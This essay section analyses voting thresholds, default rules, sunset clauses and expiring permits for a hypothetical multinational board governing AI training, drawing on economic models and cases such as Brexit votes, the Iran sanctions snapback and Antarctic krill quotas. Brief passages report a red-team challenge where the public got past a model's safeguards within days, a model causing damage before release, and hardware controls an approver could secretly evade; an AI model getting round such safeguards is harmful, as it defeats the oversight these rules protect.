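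The evidence on how much quasi-option value matters in practice is limited. The OECD chapter cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

### Voters who ignore the value of waiting

A careful person deciding alone would consider the value of waiting, but voters may not. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) show this in *Brexit* with a model of a large electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to leave a union. A vote to leave is final, but after a vote to remain, the electorate can vote again in the next period.

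Remaining gives every voter a payoff of ½ in each period. Leaving gives 1 to the voters it currently suits, the winners, and 0 to everyone else. Events such as a recession change the share of winners from one period to the next, and no voter knows in advance whether they will be a winner.

If the electorate could reverse a decision to leave, the best policy would be to follow the current majority. Because it can't, it should leave only when the winners outnumber the losers by enough to justify giving up later choices. But a current winner gains ½ from leaving now and, unless waiting is worth more than that, votes to leave just as they would if the decision were reversible. The voting rule therefore has to prevent the electorate from leaving too early.

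The right threshold depends on *δ*, the weight that voters place on the next period's payoffs. If the share of winners is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, Moldovanu and Rosar's equation for the best threshold *p* becomes

*p − ½ = δp²/2*.

| *δ* | Best threshold for the irreversible option |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 76% |
| 0.95 | 82% |

The common two-thirds rule is therefore right only for fairly impatient voters. A board that expects to face the same choice for many years would need a higher threshold.

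A low threshold can also lead voters to an outcome that none of them wants. In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's examples, 43% of voters on average would currently gain from leaving the union. With *δ* at 0.9, everyone, including these voters, would be better off if the union never broke up. If voters expect each other to keep voting to remain, they all do. But if they expect each other to vote for whatever suits them now, leaving has a 40% chance of winning each vote under simple majority. Those who would currently gain then vote to leave, because remaining would probably not last.

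In this example, the bad outcome is possible at any threshold up to about 78%, but not above that. A higher threshold works because it makes an early exit less likely, which gives voters more reason to protect the option of remaining.

Moldovanu and Rosar also found that as voters become more patient, the loss from setting the threshold too low can grow without limit. The loss from setting it too high stays small because, if leaving is usually the better choice, even voters who would currently lose by leaving start voting for it when they see how long the rule would otherwise delay it.

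This result depends on voters changing sides. If the same voters always gained from leaving, the future would look like the present and a simple majority would be best. Governments on an AI board would probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Voting twice

An earlier version of the paper, Moldovanu and Rosar's *Brexit: Dynamic Voting with an Irreversible Option*, considers rules that require majorities in two consecutive periods before the electorate can leave. These rules avoid the bad outcome without requiring exactly the right threshold. A second vote helps even if voters consider only the present. If each vote had a 40% chance of producing a majority for leaving, the first majority would take 2.5 votes on average, and two in a row would take about nine.

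The 2021 version studies a rule under which leaving or remaining becomes final if it wins by a large enough margin, and any closer result leads to another vote. Nigel Farage, who campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, suggested something similar before the 2016 referendum. He said that losing by 52% to 48% would be "unfinished business" but that losing by two-thirds to one-third would end the matter.

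Under this rule, voters who fear a bad decision later can hope to settle the question in favour of remaining. That makes remaining more attractive, and if voters are patient enough, even current winners vote for it. In the example with 43% winners, this requires *δ* to be above about 0.92.

The rule treats both options alike, which answers the common complaint that supermajorities have a conservative bias. According to Goodin and List (2006), in *Special majorities rationalized*, this complaint applies only to asymmetrical rules, but symmetrical rules often produce no verdict. Voters can then try again in the next period while the union continues. An AI board that reached no verdict on a training run would still need a default until the next vote, and if that default moved in the meantime, the board would then face a different question.

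### How a higher threshold can speed up a project

Raising the threshold can also make people vote less cautiously. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) finds that a supermajority rule can have this effect on the first vote when a group can either start an irreversible project now or vote on it again in a second period.

Suppose the nine-member board is deciding whether to release a model's weights to the public. In any given year, each member has an even chance of gaining 1 from a release, independently of the others and of the previous year. The release also adds security risk that lowers every member's payoff by *c* a year. Members know whether they would benefit this year but not next year. If they don't release the weights now, they vote again next year, which is the last year.

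Let *c* be 0.15, so that the release is good for the group as a whole. A member that would not benefit this year can expect 0.5 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.2 from an immediate release. If next year's motion needs only five votes, waiting is worth 0.24 to this member, so it votes no. If the motion needs six, the project is more likely to fail next year, so waiting is worth only 0.14 and the member votes yes, as does everybody else.

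Now let *c* be 0.77, which makes the release a bad idea. A member that would benefit this year can expect 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.77 = −0.04 from releasing the weights now. Under the five-vote rule, waiting is worth −0.07, because the others might release the weights next year anyway. The member therefore votes for a release it expects to lose from, to get this year's benefit. Under a six-vote rule, waiting is worth −0.01, so it votes no.

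| Cost to each member per year | Chance of immediate release, five votes needed | Chance of immediate release, six votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.77 | 50% | 0% |

The higher threshold improves both decisions, because members worry less about what the others will do next year. If *c* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best threshold is between about 64% and two-thirds for a group of any size, and six votes for a group of nine. Simple majority is the worst choice, worse even than unanimity, though it would have been best without a second vote.

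Messner and Polborn also found that the chance to wait can hurt a group. An individual who can postpone a decision is never worse off, since they can always decide at once. But a group of more than five members that votes twice, even with the best threshold that stays the same for both votes, does worse on average than one that decides once and for all by simple majority. Groups can avoid the loss by setting a low threshold for the first vote and a higher one for the second. Messner and Polborn doubt that this is usually practical, because somebody would have to judge whether a proposal was really new. An AI developer might well be able to present an old training run as a new one.

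One result seems to contradict the principle that reversible choices should need fewer votes. When the group may be able to cancel the project in the second period, the best threshold does not fall, and in larger groups it rises to between 64% and 75%, with the same supermajority required to cancel. Members who know that a decision will last judge the project by its average effect over both periods, whereas under simple majority each vote depends on who benefits at the time.

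In Messner and Polborn's model, a default that is hard to change helps because no member expects to lean one way in future. Dziuda and Loeper's governments do expect to, so they defend defaults even when they currently want something else. Messner and Polborn note that their model fits poorly when voters are fairly certain of their future preferences, and that the best threshold moves towards simple majority as preferences become more persistent. Governments on an AI board would probably form lasting camps, so the case for a supermajority is stronger for irreversible steps than for ordinary ones.

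### Learning only by trying

In both of these models, voters learn just by waiting. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2009) instead studies groups that can learn only by experimenting. A reform suits some members and not others, and they find out gradually while it is in force. The group can return to a safe alternative at any time, but learning then stops.

Sharing control discourages experiments because it creates two risks that a person deciding alone does not face. In what Strulovici calls the loser trap, a member turns out to lose from the reform but a majority of winners keeps it in place. In winner frustration, a member turns out to win but the others abandon the reform.

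Suppose the nine governments are considering using a new model throughout their public services. It is worth 2 a year to a country it suits and nothing to other countries, while the existing systems are worth 1 a year to every country. Four governments already know that the model suits them, and the other five each have a 0.3 chance that it does. The trial is free and quick, and five votes decide.

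As soon as one more government discovers it is a winner, the five winners can keep the model permanently. An undecided government has a one-in-five chance of being that fifth winner, which is worth an extra 1 a year. Otherwise it is stuck with a model worth 0.6 a year to it on average, a loss of 0.4. The trial is therefore worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.12 to each undecided government, and all five vote against it. Yet adopting the model permanently would leave the nine governments better off by 2 a year in total, and a single decision-maker would never refuse a free trial.

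No fixed threshold solves this in every case. Requiring unanimity prevents the loser trap but makes winners more likely to be frustrated. Strulovici shows that a rising threshold can produce the best result for the group as a whole. A good reform should gain more known winners over time, so the group can require few votes at first and more later. Messner and Polborn's threshold is also low for the first vote and higher for the second, but for a different reason.

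Training a dangerous model fits a variation that Strulovici treats more briefly, in which members learn from accidents and grow more confident with each month without one. Groups may then stop too early or continue too long, because undecided members ignore the losses of those already harmed. If an accident harmed only one of the nine countries, the other eight might continue an experiment that was bad for the group as a whole.

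A laboratory study, *Collective experimentation*, compared simple majority with the rule that was best in theory, which barred votes in the middle of an experiment. Simple majority did better. People may therefore behave too differently from the theory for a board to rely on a finely calculated voting schedule.

Payments between members can also help a committee start and stop a reform at the right time. *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution and Voting Rules* (Anesi and Bowen, 2018) models a committee whose members know who would gain from a reform but not whether it works. Without payments, the committee usually starts or stops at the wrong time. If nobody has a veto, members can reach the best outcome with even small payments. If someone does, the payments must be larger, so a joint project that gives one state a veto would have more trouble both starting risky work and ending it.

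### Which AI decisions members could reverse

A joint AI project would make several decisions that people often group together as "development", and these differ in how much members could undo.

| Decision | What members could undo | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a training run | Halt it and delete the weights | Stolen copies, the staff's knowledge of new methods, damage the model did during training |
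| Use the model inside the project | Cut off its access | Its research results, and code it wrote that other systems use |
| Offer it to the public through the project's servers | Withdraw the service | Harm already done, and rival models trained on its outputs |
| Publish its weights or training methods | Almost nothing | Copies that anyone can keep and modify |

With the earlier numbers and a 0.7 chance that each step is safe, continuing training (the first row) would be worth 6.4 if members could undo a harmful month at a loss of 2, against 6.3 for waiting. Publishing the weights at once (the last row) would be worth only 1 if publishing a harmful model caused a loss of 20. The same board could therefore reasonably let five members approve another month of training but require seven votes to publish the weights.

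The case for treating training as reversible depends heavily on security. If there is a 2% chance that somebody steals a harmful model before the board deletes it, and theft makes the loss 20, the value of continuing falls just below that of waiting. The model may also cause damage itself, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face before any release. In an interview that Tom Reed summarised, the guest said that developers whose experiment produces a weak model notice and try again, but a serious enough failure to control a strong one may be irreversible.

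Members can also learn about the current model during a pause, because staff can test the last checkpoint. This learning is independent in Hanemann's sense, meaning it does not depend on further training. But staff cannot test abilities that only further training would produce, which favours continuing in short steps, provided each step is small enough to undo.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar view about when to wait. Under many of the assumptions he considers, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He considers the interests of people alive now, many of whom might die without the medical progress such AI could bring, so he accepts higher risks than someone who gave more weight to future generations would. His plan also assumes that developers can contain a finished system while they examine it.

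Governments could also try to make decisions easier to reverse. Niesen and Patberg argued in *After Brexit, the UK should have a democratic right of return* that a fully democratic decision has to be reversible. On this view, Britain needed a way back into the European Union, whatever the margin of the vote to leave. In Rodriguez and Cox's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and keep the transition reversible in the meantime. A joint project could do something similar on a smaller scale by keeping its weights secret and giving outsiders access in stages.

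### When waiting is hard to undo

The rule that an irreversible option needs more votes gives no clear answer if both options are irreversible. The OECD chapter uses climate policy as an example. A government may spend money it cannot recover if it acts, or allow irreversible warming if it waits for better science.

For an AI project, a lost lead may be permanent. Suppose that waiting for a year brings a probability *r* that a careless rival overtakes the project and causes a harm of −20, and that going ahead would prevent this. Waiting is then worth 6.3(1 − *r*) − 20*r*, which falls below 1 when *r* is greater than about 0.2. If the rival were as careful as the project, and the project lost only its own benefit by being overtaken, *r* would have to exceed 0.84 for the value of waiting to fall below 1. To know whether a pause is the reversible option, members therefore have to judge both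 how close their rivals are and how dangerous they are.

A pause may also be permanent if no coalition has the votes to lift it. In the original example, this risk should hardly affect the decision. Going ahead at once was worth only 1 and waiting a year was worth 6.3, so waiting would remain better even with an 80% chance that the pause never ended. The risk matters more when the plan is almost certainly safe. If the chance of safety is 0.95, going ahead is worth 8.5 and waiting 8.55, so a 1% chance of a permanent pause is enough to make going ahead better. Governments would therefore have most reason to fear a pause they could not lift when the danger from training was slight, as it might be in an ordinary month.

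A project's rules cannot bring back stolen weights, and they have limited influence over outside rivals. But a pause that no coalition can lift is permanent only because of the project's voting rules, which the founders can write differently.

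## Rules that set the default on purpose

Founders can keep a pause from becoming permanent with a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless members vote to renew it. They can put one on pauses, so that training resumes automatically, or on training permits, so that training halts automatically. In either case, the next default no longer depends on how members vote today, so members have nothing to gain by voting to protect it.

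### The committee of three with expiry dates

In the committee of three, two members could pause training and all three had to agree to resume it. When each decision carried over, members who looked ahead almost never paused.

Suppose the founders keep those thresholds but make every pause lapse at the next meeting. Member 2, which usually favours training, now agrees to a pause whenever it wants one, because it no longer fears that member 1 will prolong it. Training goes ahead at 69% of meetings. If training permits lapse instead, all three members must approve training each time. Member 1 is the hardest to persuade and agrees at 38% of meetings.

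| Rule | Share of meetings with training | Member 1's average payoff | Member 2's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions carry over, starting with a run | 0.9996 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Every pause lapses | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Every training permit lapses | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Members 1 and 2 both do better under either expiry rule than under a run that never stops. Even lapsing permits help member 2, because it gets a pause whenever it wants one. The two rules give these members almost the same combined payoff, about 1.48 per meeting, which is little reason to prefer either rule. Member 3, which leans furthest towards training, would rather let the pauses lapse. Counting harm to people outside the committee, which the model leaves out, might favour lapsing permits. The model also assumes that stopping and restarting cost nothing, although a real project would have idle chips.

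Dziuda and Loeper distinguish automatic sunset clauses, which apply to every decision of a certain kind, from clauses that members attach case by case. An automatic clause works like a fixed default. In 24 American states, for example, certain agencies, boards and commissions close on a set date unless legislators act. When members choose case by case, they can argue about the end date as well as the policy, and the policy's supporters have a reason to leave the date out.

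### When a fixed default does better

Dziuda and Loeper proved that in their two-member model, some fixed default always gives members at least as high a combined payoff as an inherited one. Under a fixed default, members who want the same thing adopt it. When they disagree, the founders' default applies, and the founders can choose the one that gives members the higher average payoff in such cases. Under an inherited default, members sometimes reject a change that both want, and when they disagree, whatever an earlier vote produced stays in place.

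The proof assumes that founders can set different defaults for different situations. If they must choose one for all time, an inherited default can sometimes do better. Suppose calm and dangerous periods each last for years. In a dangerous period, both governments soon agree to pause, and the pause remains a suitable default until the danger passes. A fixed default of training would instead apply whenever they disagreed during that period. Dziuda and Loeper expect the advantage of an inherited default to be small even then, because it exists only if the voting bias is weak. That requires members with similar preferences, who seldom disagree.

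Another exception arises when the members do not always rank in the same order. Suppose government A would slightly prefer a pause today, but B badly wants to train. Under a fixed default of a pause, A votes no and B cannot train. Under an inherited default, A might vote to train to protect its future position, which would happen to be better for the two combined. Even so, Dziuda and Loeper found in their 2010 draft that a fixed default raises total welfare under fairly mild conditions.

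A default rule can help the group but hurt one member. In the solved case, governments A and B have average preferences for training of 1 and 0.01. If they inherit a run and each decision carries over, training practically never stops, and A averages 1.00 per meeting while B averages 0.01. If pauses lapse, A averages 1.17 and B 0.49, so both should accept the change. If permits lapse, B's average rises to 0.80 but A's falls to 0.81, so A would refuse. A renewal rule may therefore be hard to adopt once a run has begun, even when it would help the members as a group.

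### Permanent and temporary budgets

An inherited default has the clear advantage of stability when different people take turns making proposals. Suppose government A wants the project to spend $4 billion a year, government B wants $6 billion, and both must agree. Each government's loss is the square of the difference, in billions of dollars, between the budget and its ideal. If a coin toss decides who proposes and the default is no money at all, A proposes $4 billion, B proposes $6 billion, and the other accepts either. Each government's average loss is 2. With a steady budget of $5 billion, each would lose only 1. If they had agreed on $5 billion earlier and that figure carried over, neither could change it.

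The economists Renee Bowen, Ying Chen and Hülya Eraslan compared the two kinds of default in *Mandatory Versus Discretionary Spending* (2014). They found that, before knowing who will hold power, both parties expect to do better if spending on a public good carries over, provided that the parties are patient, power changes hands often and they do not disagree too strongly. The parties' preferences stay constant in this model, so it leaves out the changing preferences that make inherited defaults harmful for Dziuda and Loeper's governments.

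*Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) lets preferences change over time. Suppose A wants to spend $6 billion this year and B wants $8 billion, but next year they will want $4 billion and $6 billion. If they agree on $7 billion and it carries over as the default, the next budget will be $5 billion or $6 billion, depending on who proposes it. Both would rather have $5.5 billion for sure. If the default is zero instead, next year's range is wider.

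Members can do better by approving $5 billion permanently and another $2 billion for this year only. Total spending is then $7 billion this year and $5 billion next year, no matter who proposes. Bowen and colleagues show that when members have more than two years to plan for, they need several expiry dates so that they can set each later year's default separately.

A joint AI project could divide its work in a similar way. Small runs that test safeguards could continue without renewal, while permission for the largest run would lapse every few months unless renewed. A deadlock would then stop the dangerous work while the safeguard tests continued.

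There is little laboratory evidence on this question. Duffy and Kim (2023), in *Public good bargaining under mandatory and discretionary rules*, tested the 2014 model, in which two parties divide a fixed sum between a public good and their own accounts. Preferences in that model do not change, so the test cannot show whether a fixed default helps members respond to events. In experiments by Agranov and colleagues, committees started every budget from the same default, yet coalitions persisted from one budget to the next and members punished each other for earlier votes. A fixed default removes one link between votes, but governments will still remember who voted against them.

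### The length of a permit

An expiry date can also help whoever writes the permit. In the example of the run that gains one level of ability a month, monthly permits that need six votes halt training at level 4.

Suppose the project's director writes the only motion and asks for a single eight-month permit at the start. If the motion fails, there is no training. Member 4 wants level 4, which is as close to level 8 as to level 0, so it votes yes, as do members 5 to 9. The run reaches level 8, two levels past the point where a six-vote stop rule would have halted it. The threat of no run gives the director the same advantage that the threat of closed schools gave Oregon's superintendents.

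Founders can avoid this by limiting how long permits last and letting the board revoke them early. With a two-month limit, the run still halts at level 4. If members can revoke an eight-month permit with six votes, they will stop the run at level 6.

### Approval by silence

Under approval by silence, a request succeeds after a set time unless enough members object. The draft treaty's 30-day rule for mid-sized runs works this way, except that an agency's staff rather than member governments must respond. If everyone responds, approval by silence can give the same result as an ordinary vote. On the nine-member board, for example, requiring six votes in favour is equivalent to letting four objections block a request.

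This board's ordinary votes and approval by silence differ when some members do not reply, because a missing reply counts as a no in an ordinary vote but as a yes under approval by silence. The table shows the chance that a request succeeds if each member independently has a 30% chance of not replying.

| Chance that each member favours the request | Everyone replies, either rule | Some do not reply, six votes needed | Some do not reply, four objections needed to block |
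|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.003 | less than 0.001 | 0.15 |

Counting silence as approval works well for harmless requests, since absent members would otherwise hold up most of them. But it also lets through about one in seven of the requests that nearly everyone opposes. A company could raise that share by filing many requests at once or sending them during a holiday. The board could guard against this by allowing silent approval only for small runs and sending a request to a full vote after a single objection.

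### Reversed votes and the return of sanctions on Iran

In a reversed vote, members decide whether to prevent an outcome that will otherwise happen. The United Nations Security Council held one in September 2025. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council had lifted sanctions through Resolution 2231. If a party to the agreement notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Diplomats called this mechanism the "snapback".

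A new resolution imposing sanctions would have needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have blocked it. The design instead required a resolution to keep the sanctions from returning. Russia and China needed nine votes to pass one, and the United States, Britain or France could veto it.

France, Germany and Britain gave notice in late August 2025. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to continue the relief (Mishra 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. On 26 September China and Russia proposed a six-month extension, which also lost by four votes to nine with two abstentions (Scoop 2025, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*). The sanctions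 were due to return the next day.

The reversed vote probably decided the outcome. Nine members opposed continued relief, and an ordinary resolution to end it would have needed nine votes. But Russia and China both voted for relief, so one of them would presumably have vetoed that resolution.

Council members then disputed whether the notice was valid. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records Russia's statement that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" for it. China blamed the United States for abandoning the agreement. Britain replied that the resolution required only that a participant notify the Council of serious non-performance. A reversed vote can settle the Council's formal position, but a government that thinks the notice was invalid may still refuse to apply the sanctions.

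The threat also created a deadline for bargaining. Britain said it had offered Iran an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with nuclear inspectors, dealt with concerns over its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the inspectors in September, but the European governments thought it insufficient.

An AI board could let any member give notice of a serious incident, which would halt training unless six members voted within 30 days to continue. The board would need to vote only after a notice, whereas a renewal rule would require regular votes. The founders would also have to decide whether training continues during the 30 days. Sanctions relief continued while the Council debated, but a model left in training for a month could gain further abilities, so an immediate halt might be safer. To discourage false alarms, the rules could limit how often one member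 may give notice.

Ending the halt needs a separate rule. Lifting the restored sanctions would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. If a halted run likewise needed six votes to restart, members might hesitate to give notice for the same reason member 2 refused to pause.

### Defaults tied to a measurement

Founders can also write down a different default for each situation, so that nobody has to vote when circumstances change. American unemployment insurance, for example, pays benefits for longer when unemployment indicators reach a set level. Dziuda and Loeper note that the Netherlands links pensions to the returns of the pension fund, while Sweden and France link them to life expectancy.

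Bowen and colleagues show why such rules can last. In their model, the first proposer chooses a rule that sets the level of spending for every possible state of the economy, and the other party accepts it. The rule is efficient, meaning no other plan would make one party better off without harming the other. A later proposer therefore cannot find a change that benefits itself and that the other party would accept.

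The measured condition can also trigger a penalty. In some years since 1990, Congress has capped the spending it must renew annually. If legislators exceed the cap, the government makes across-the-board cuts to non-exempt programmes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Distinguishing Between Discretionary and Mandatory Spending* explains. Because the cuts fall on both parties' priorities, neither gains much by letting them happen.

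A limit on training computation could adjust in a similar way. To keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, a treaty could cut its limit by two-thirds each year unless members voted otherwise. The United States and China would then need an agreement to loosen the limit in real terms, but not to keep it tight. A fixed schedule would be too strict or too loose if algorithms improved at a different rate. If they improved only twofold a year, after two years a run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one trained with 44% of the original limit at the start. If they improved fourfold a year, the figure would be 178%. A limit tied to measured progress would avoid these errors, but members would have to agree on the measurement.

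Finke sees a general conflict here between accuracy and verifiability. A condition that everyone can check, such as the number of AI accidents in a year, may be a poor measure of the real danger. Companies would also try to satisfy the wording of the condition regardless of its purpose, and someone who wanted to keep a ban in place could cause accidents deliberately.

Finke's example shows how much the details of a test matter. Researchers hired people to get past a model's safeguards, and after about 3,000 hours nobody had made the model give harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A board that had agreed to relax its rules if the hired testers failed would have done so too early.

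### The krill measure that expired

An expiry date can end a safeguard as easily as it can end a permit. The 26 countries and the European Union that make up the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) decide by consensus. The Commission lets ships catch up to 620,000 tonnes a year of krill, the small crustaceans that whales, penguins and seals eat, in an area that covers the Antarctic Peninsula and the Scotia Sea. In 2009 it added a temporary measure that divided this total among four zones, to keep fishing from stripping the krill from the places where predators feed.

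CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-07* (2023) lists six renewals. The third, in 2016, lasted five years, but those in 2021, 2022 and 2023 lasted one year each. If the measure had expired in 2021, the reversion point would have been the overall limit alone. Before that deadline, the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, a campaign group, called relying on that limit alone "irresponsible" in *Moving forward not backward with krill fishery management*, and urged members to renew the measure if they could not agree on a replacement.

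In October 2024, members failed to agree on either a new krill plan or a protected area around the Antarctic Peninsula, according to ASOC's *Southern Ocean protection takes a step backwards* (2024). The measure that divided the catch among four zones lapsed. The overall limit of 620,000 tonnes remained, because CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024) keeps it in force until members agree how to divide the catch among smaller areas. The fleet could now take the whole amount wherever it liked.

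The next season the fishery reached the limit for the first time and closed on 1 August 2025, according to ASOC's *Krill fishing in the Southern Ocean is breaking records and raising alarm* (2025). In October members failed to agree on a replacement measure proposed by the European Union and others, or on a Norwegian plan to raise the limit to nearly 1.2 million tonnes, as Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) reported. The fishery closed early again in 2026, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second consecutive year*.

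Some observers blame the lapse for the record catch, though two seasons are too few to separate its effect from changes in the fleet or in the number of krill. The lapse did remove the division among zones. But the overall limit was permanent, so it still applied after the temporary one was not renewed. Fishing stopped when the fleet reached it, which limited the damage from the failed renewal.

Renewal is especially fragile when it requires consensus. If each of 27 members independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, all of them would agree only 76% of the time. Even a measure with wide support can therefore lapse, and any member can demand something else in return for agreeing to renew it. An AI treaty would be safer if its safeguards continued until members replaced them and only its permissions expired. If members insist on an expiry date for a safeguard too, they should first check what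 protections would remain without it.

### A five-year limit on AI training

Finke's proposed agreement between China and the NATO countries "should end after 5 years". During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit on training computation safely. If the parties could not agree to these conditions, they could agree to extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

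The proposal does not specify what happens if the parties agree on none of these alternatives. On the plainest reading, the agreement ends after the five years and developers may then train without limit. A government that wanted this would only have to reject every alternative. If all 33 parties had to approve an extension, and each independently had a 95% chance of doing so, it would pass 18% of the time. Finke does suggest that the founders could name a smaller group of parties whose approval would be enough.

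If the limit stayed in force instead, a government that opposed any relaxation could keep it forever, and others might refuse to join for that reason. The default also affects the terms that parties reach when they do agree. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 10 (the original limit), a cautious government wants 8 and a keen one, which writes the proposal, wants 4. If the limit lapses when they fail to agree, the cautious government will accept 4, because 0 would be worse. If the original limit stays, the cautious government can refuse anything below 6, because it would prefer 10.

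A default between these extremes could reduce both risks. The agreement might renew automatically once for two years and then raise its limit in small steps, on dates set in advance, unless members agreed on something else. Finke already expects relaxation to happen gradually. No government could then keep the limit for ever or end it overnight by refusing to agree.

An end date creates other problems. Finke notes that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could use the last year to prepare, and that the renewal conference would give companies an obvious occasion to lobby. Finke still rates fixed time limits highly for precedent and ease of checking. The example closest to AI, the New START nuclear weapons treaty between the United States and Russia, is not encouraging. It was set to last ten years, with one optional extension of up to five. The two countries extended it shortly before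 it was due to expire, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now lapsed.

### Chips that return to stricter rules

A treaty's default works only if governments and companies obey it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers chips that would enforce the default themselves. Each AI chip would contain a secure processor with a set of rules, such as a ban on certain large training runs. New rules would need the digital signatures of all the approvers, probably a few major states or groups of states. Each set of rules would expire, perhaps after three months, and the chip would lock if nobody had installed an update by then.

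The time limit stops owners from avoiding new rules by keeping the old software, but it also lets any approver shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could do this to disable its rivals. One remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the current rules when they cannot all agree on new ones. With three approvers, the number of signatures needed for an extension creates a trade-off.

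| Signatures needed to extend the current rules | Approvers who must refuse in order to shut down the chips | Approvers who could secretly extend the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

The last column matters after all three states have agreed to tighten the rules. One state could then sign an extension of the old rules for its own data centres, and the chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. If two signatures are needed, two states would have to do this together, but two states could also threaten the third with a shutdown.

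A gentler fallback would reduce the value of such threats. An expired chip could return to a stricter baseline ruleset instead of locking. Those rules might allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow network connection, and perhaps the use of models the approvers had already judged safe. Hospitals and businesses could keep using existing AI while frontier training stopped. A deadlock would then do less harm, and the system might not need extensions.

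Such a baseline would be technically very hard to build into early versions of the chips. Major states would probably also refuse to give up frontier research indefinitely, so a country might still have to make concessions to get its training chips working again. Some governments might welcome that because they think all the major powers should consent before anyone develops more dangerous AI.

### When renewals become routine

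The opposite danger is that members renew every permit without looking at it. Britain's income tax lapses every year unless Parliament votes for it again, but a government can hardly do without the money, so the vote is seldom in doubt. If a joint project's largest run employed thousands of people and cost $300 million a month, members might renew each permit just as routinely.

A routine renewal still differs from having no vote, because four alarmed members can end the run. But they will be less willing to do so if refusing renewal shuts down everything at once, so letting small runs continue makes it easier to refuse the large one.

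The project could also hold fewer votes and give members more to judge at each one. A permit might renew automatically if the model passed agreed safety tests and go to a vote if the model failed any, much like the whaling quotas for Indigenous hunters. Fewer votes would also reassure the companies doing the work. If each quarterly renewal had a 95% chance of passing, a project would have only a 54% chance of running three years without interruption, and investors might demand a higher return or stay away.

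Members who tire of renewing permits may try to end the need for renewals. A board that can issue permits by six votes could issue one for 50 years, and training would again continue by default. To prevent this, the founders would have to set the maximum permit length in the treaty, so that changing it would require the consent of governments that might one day want to refuse.
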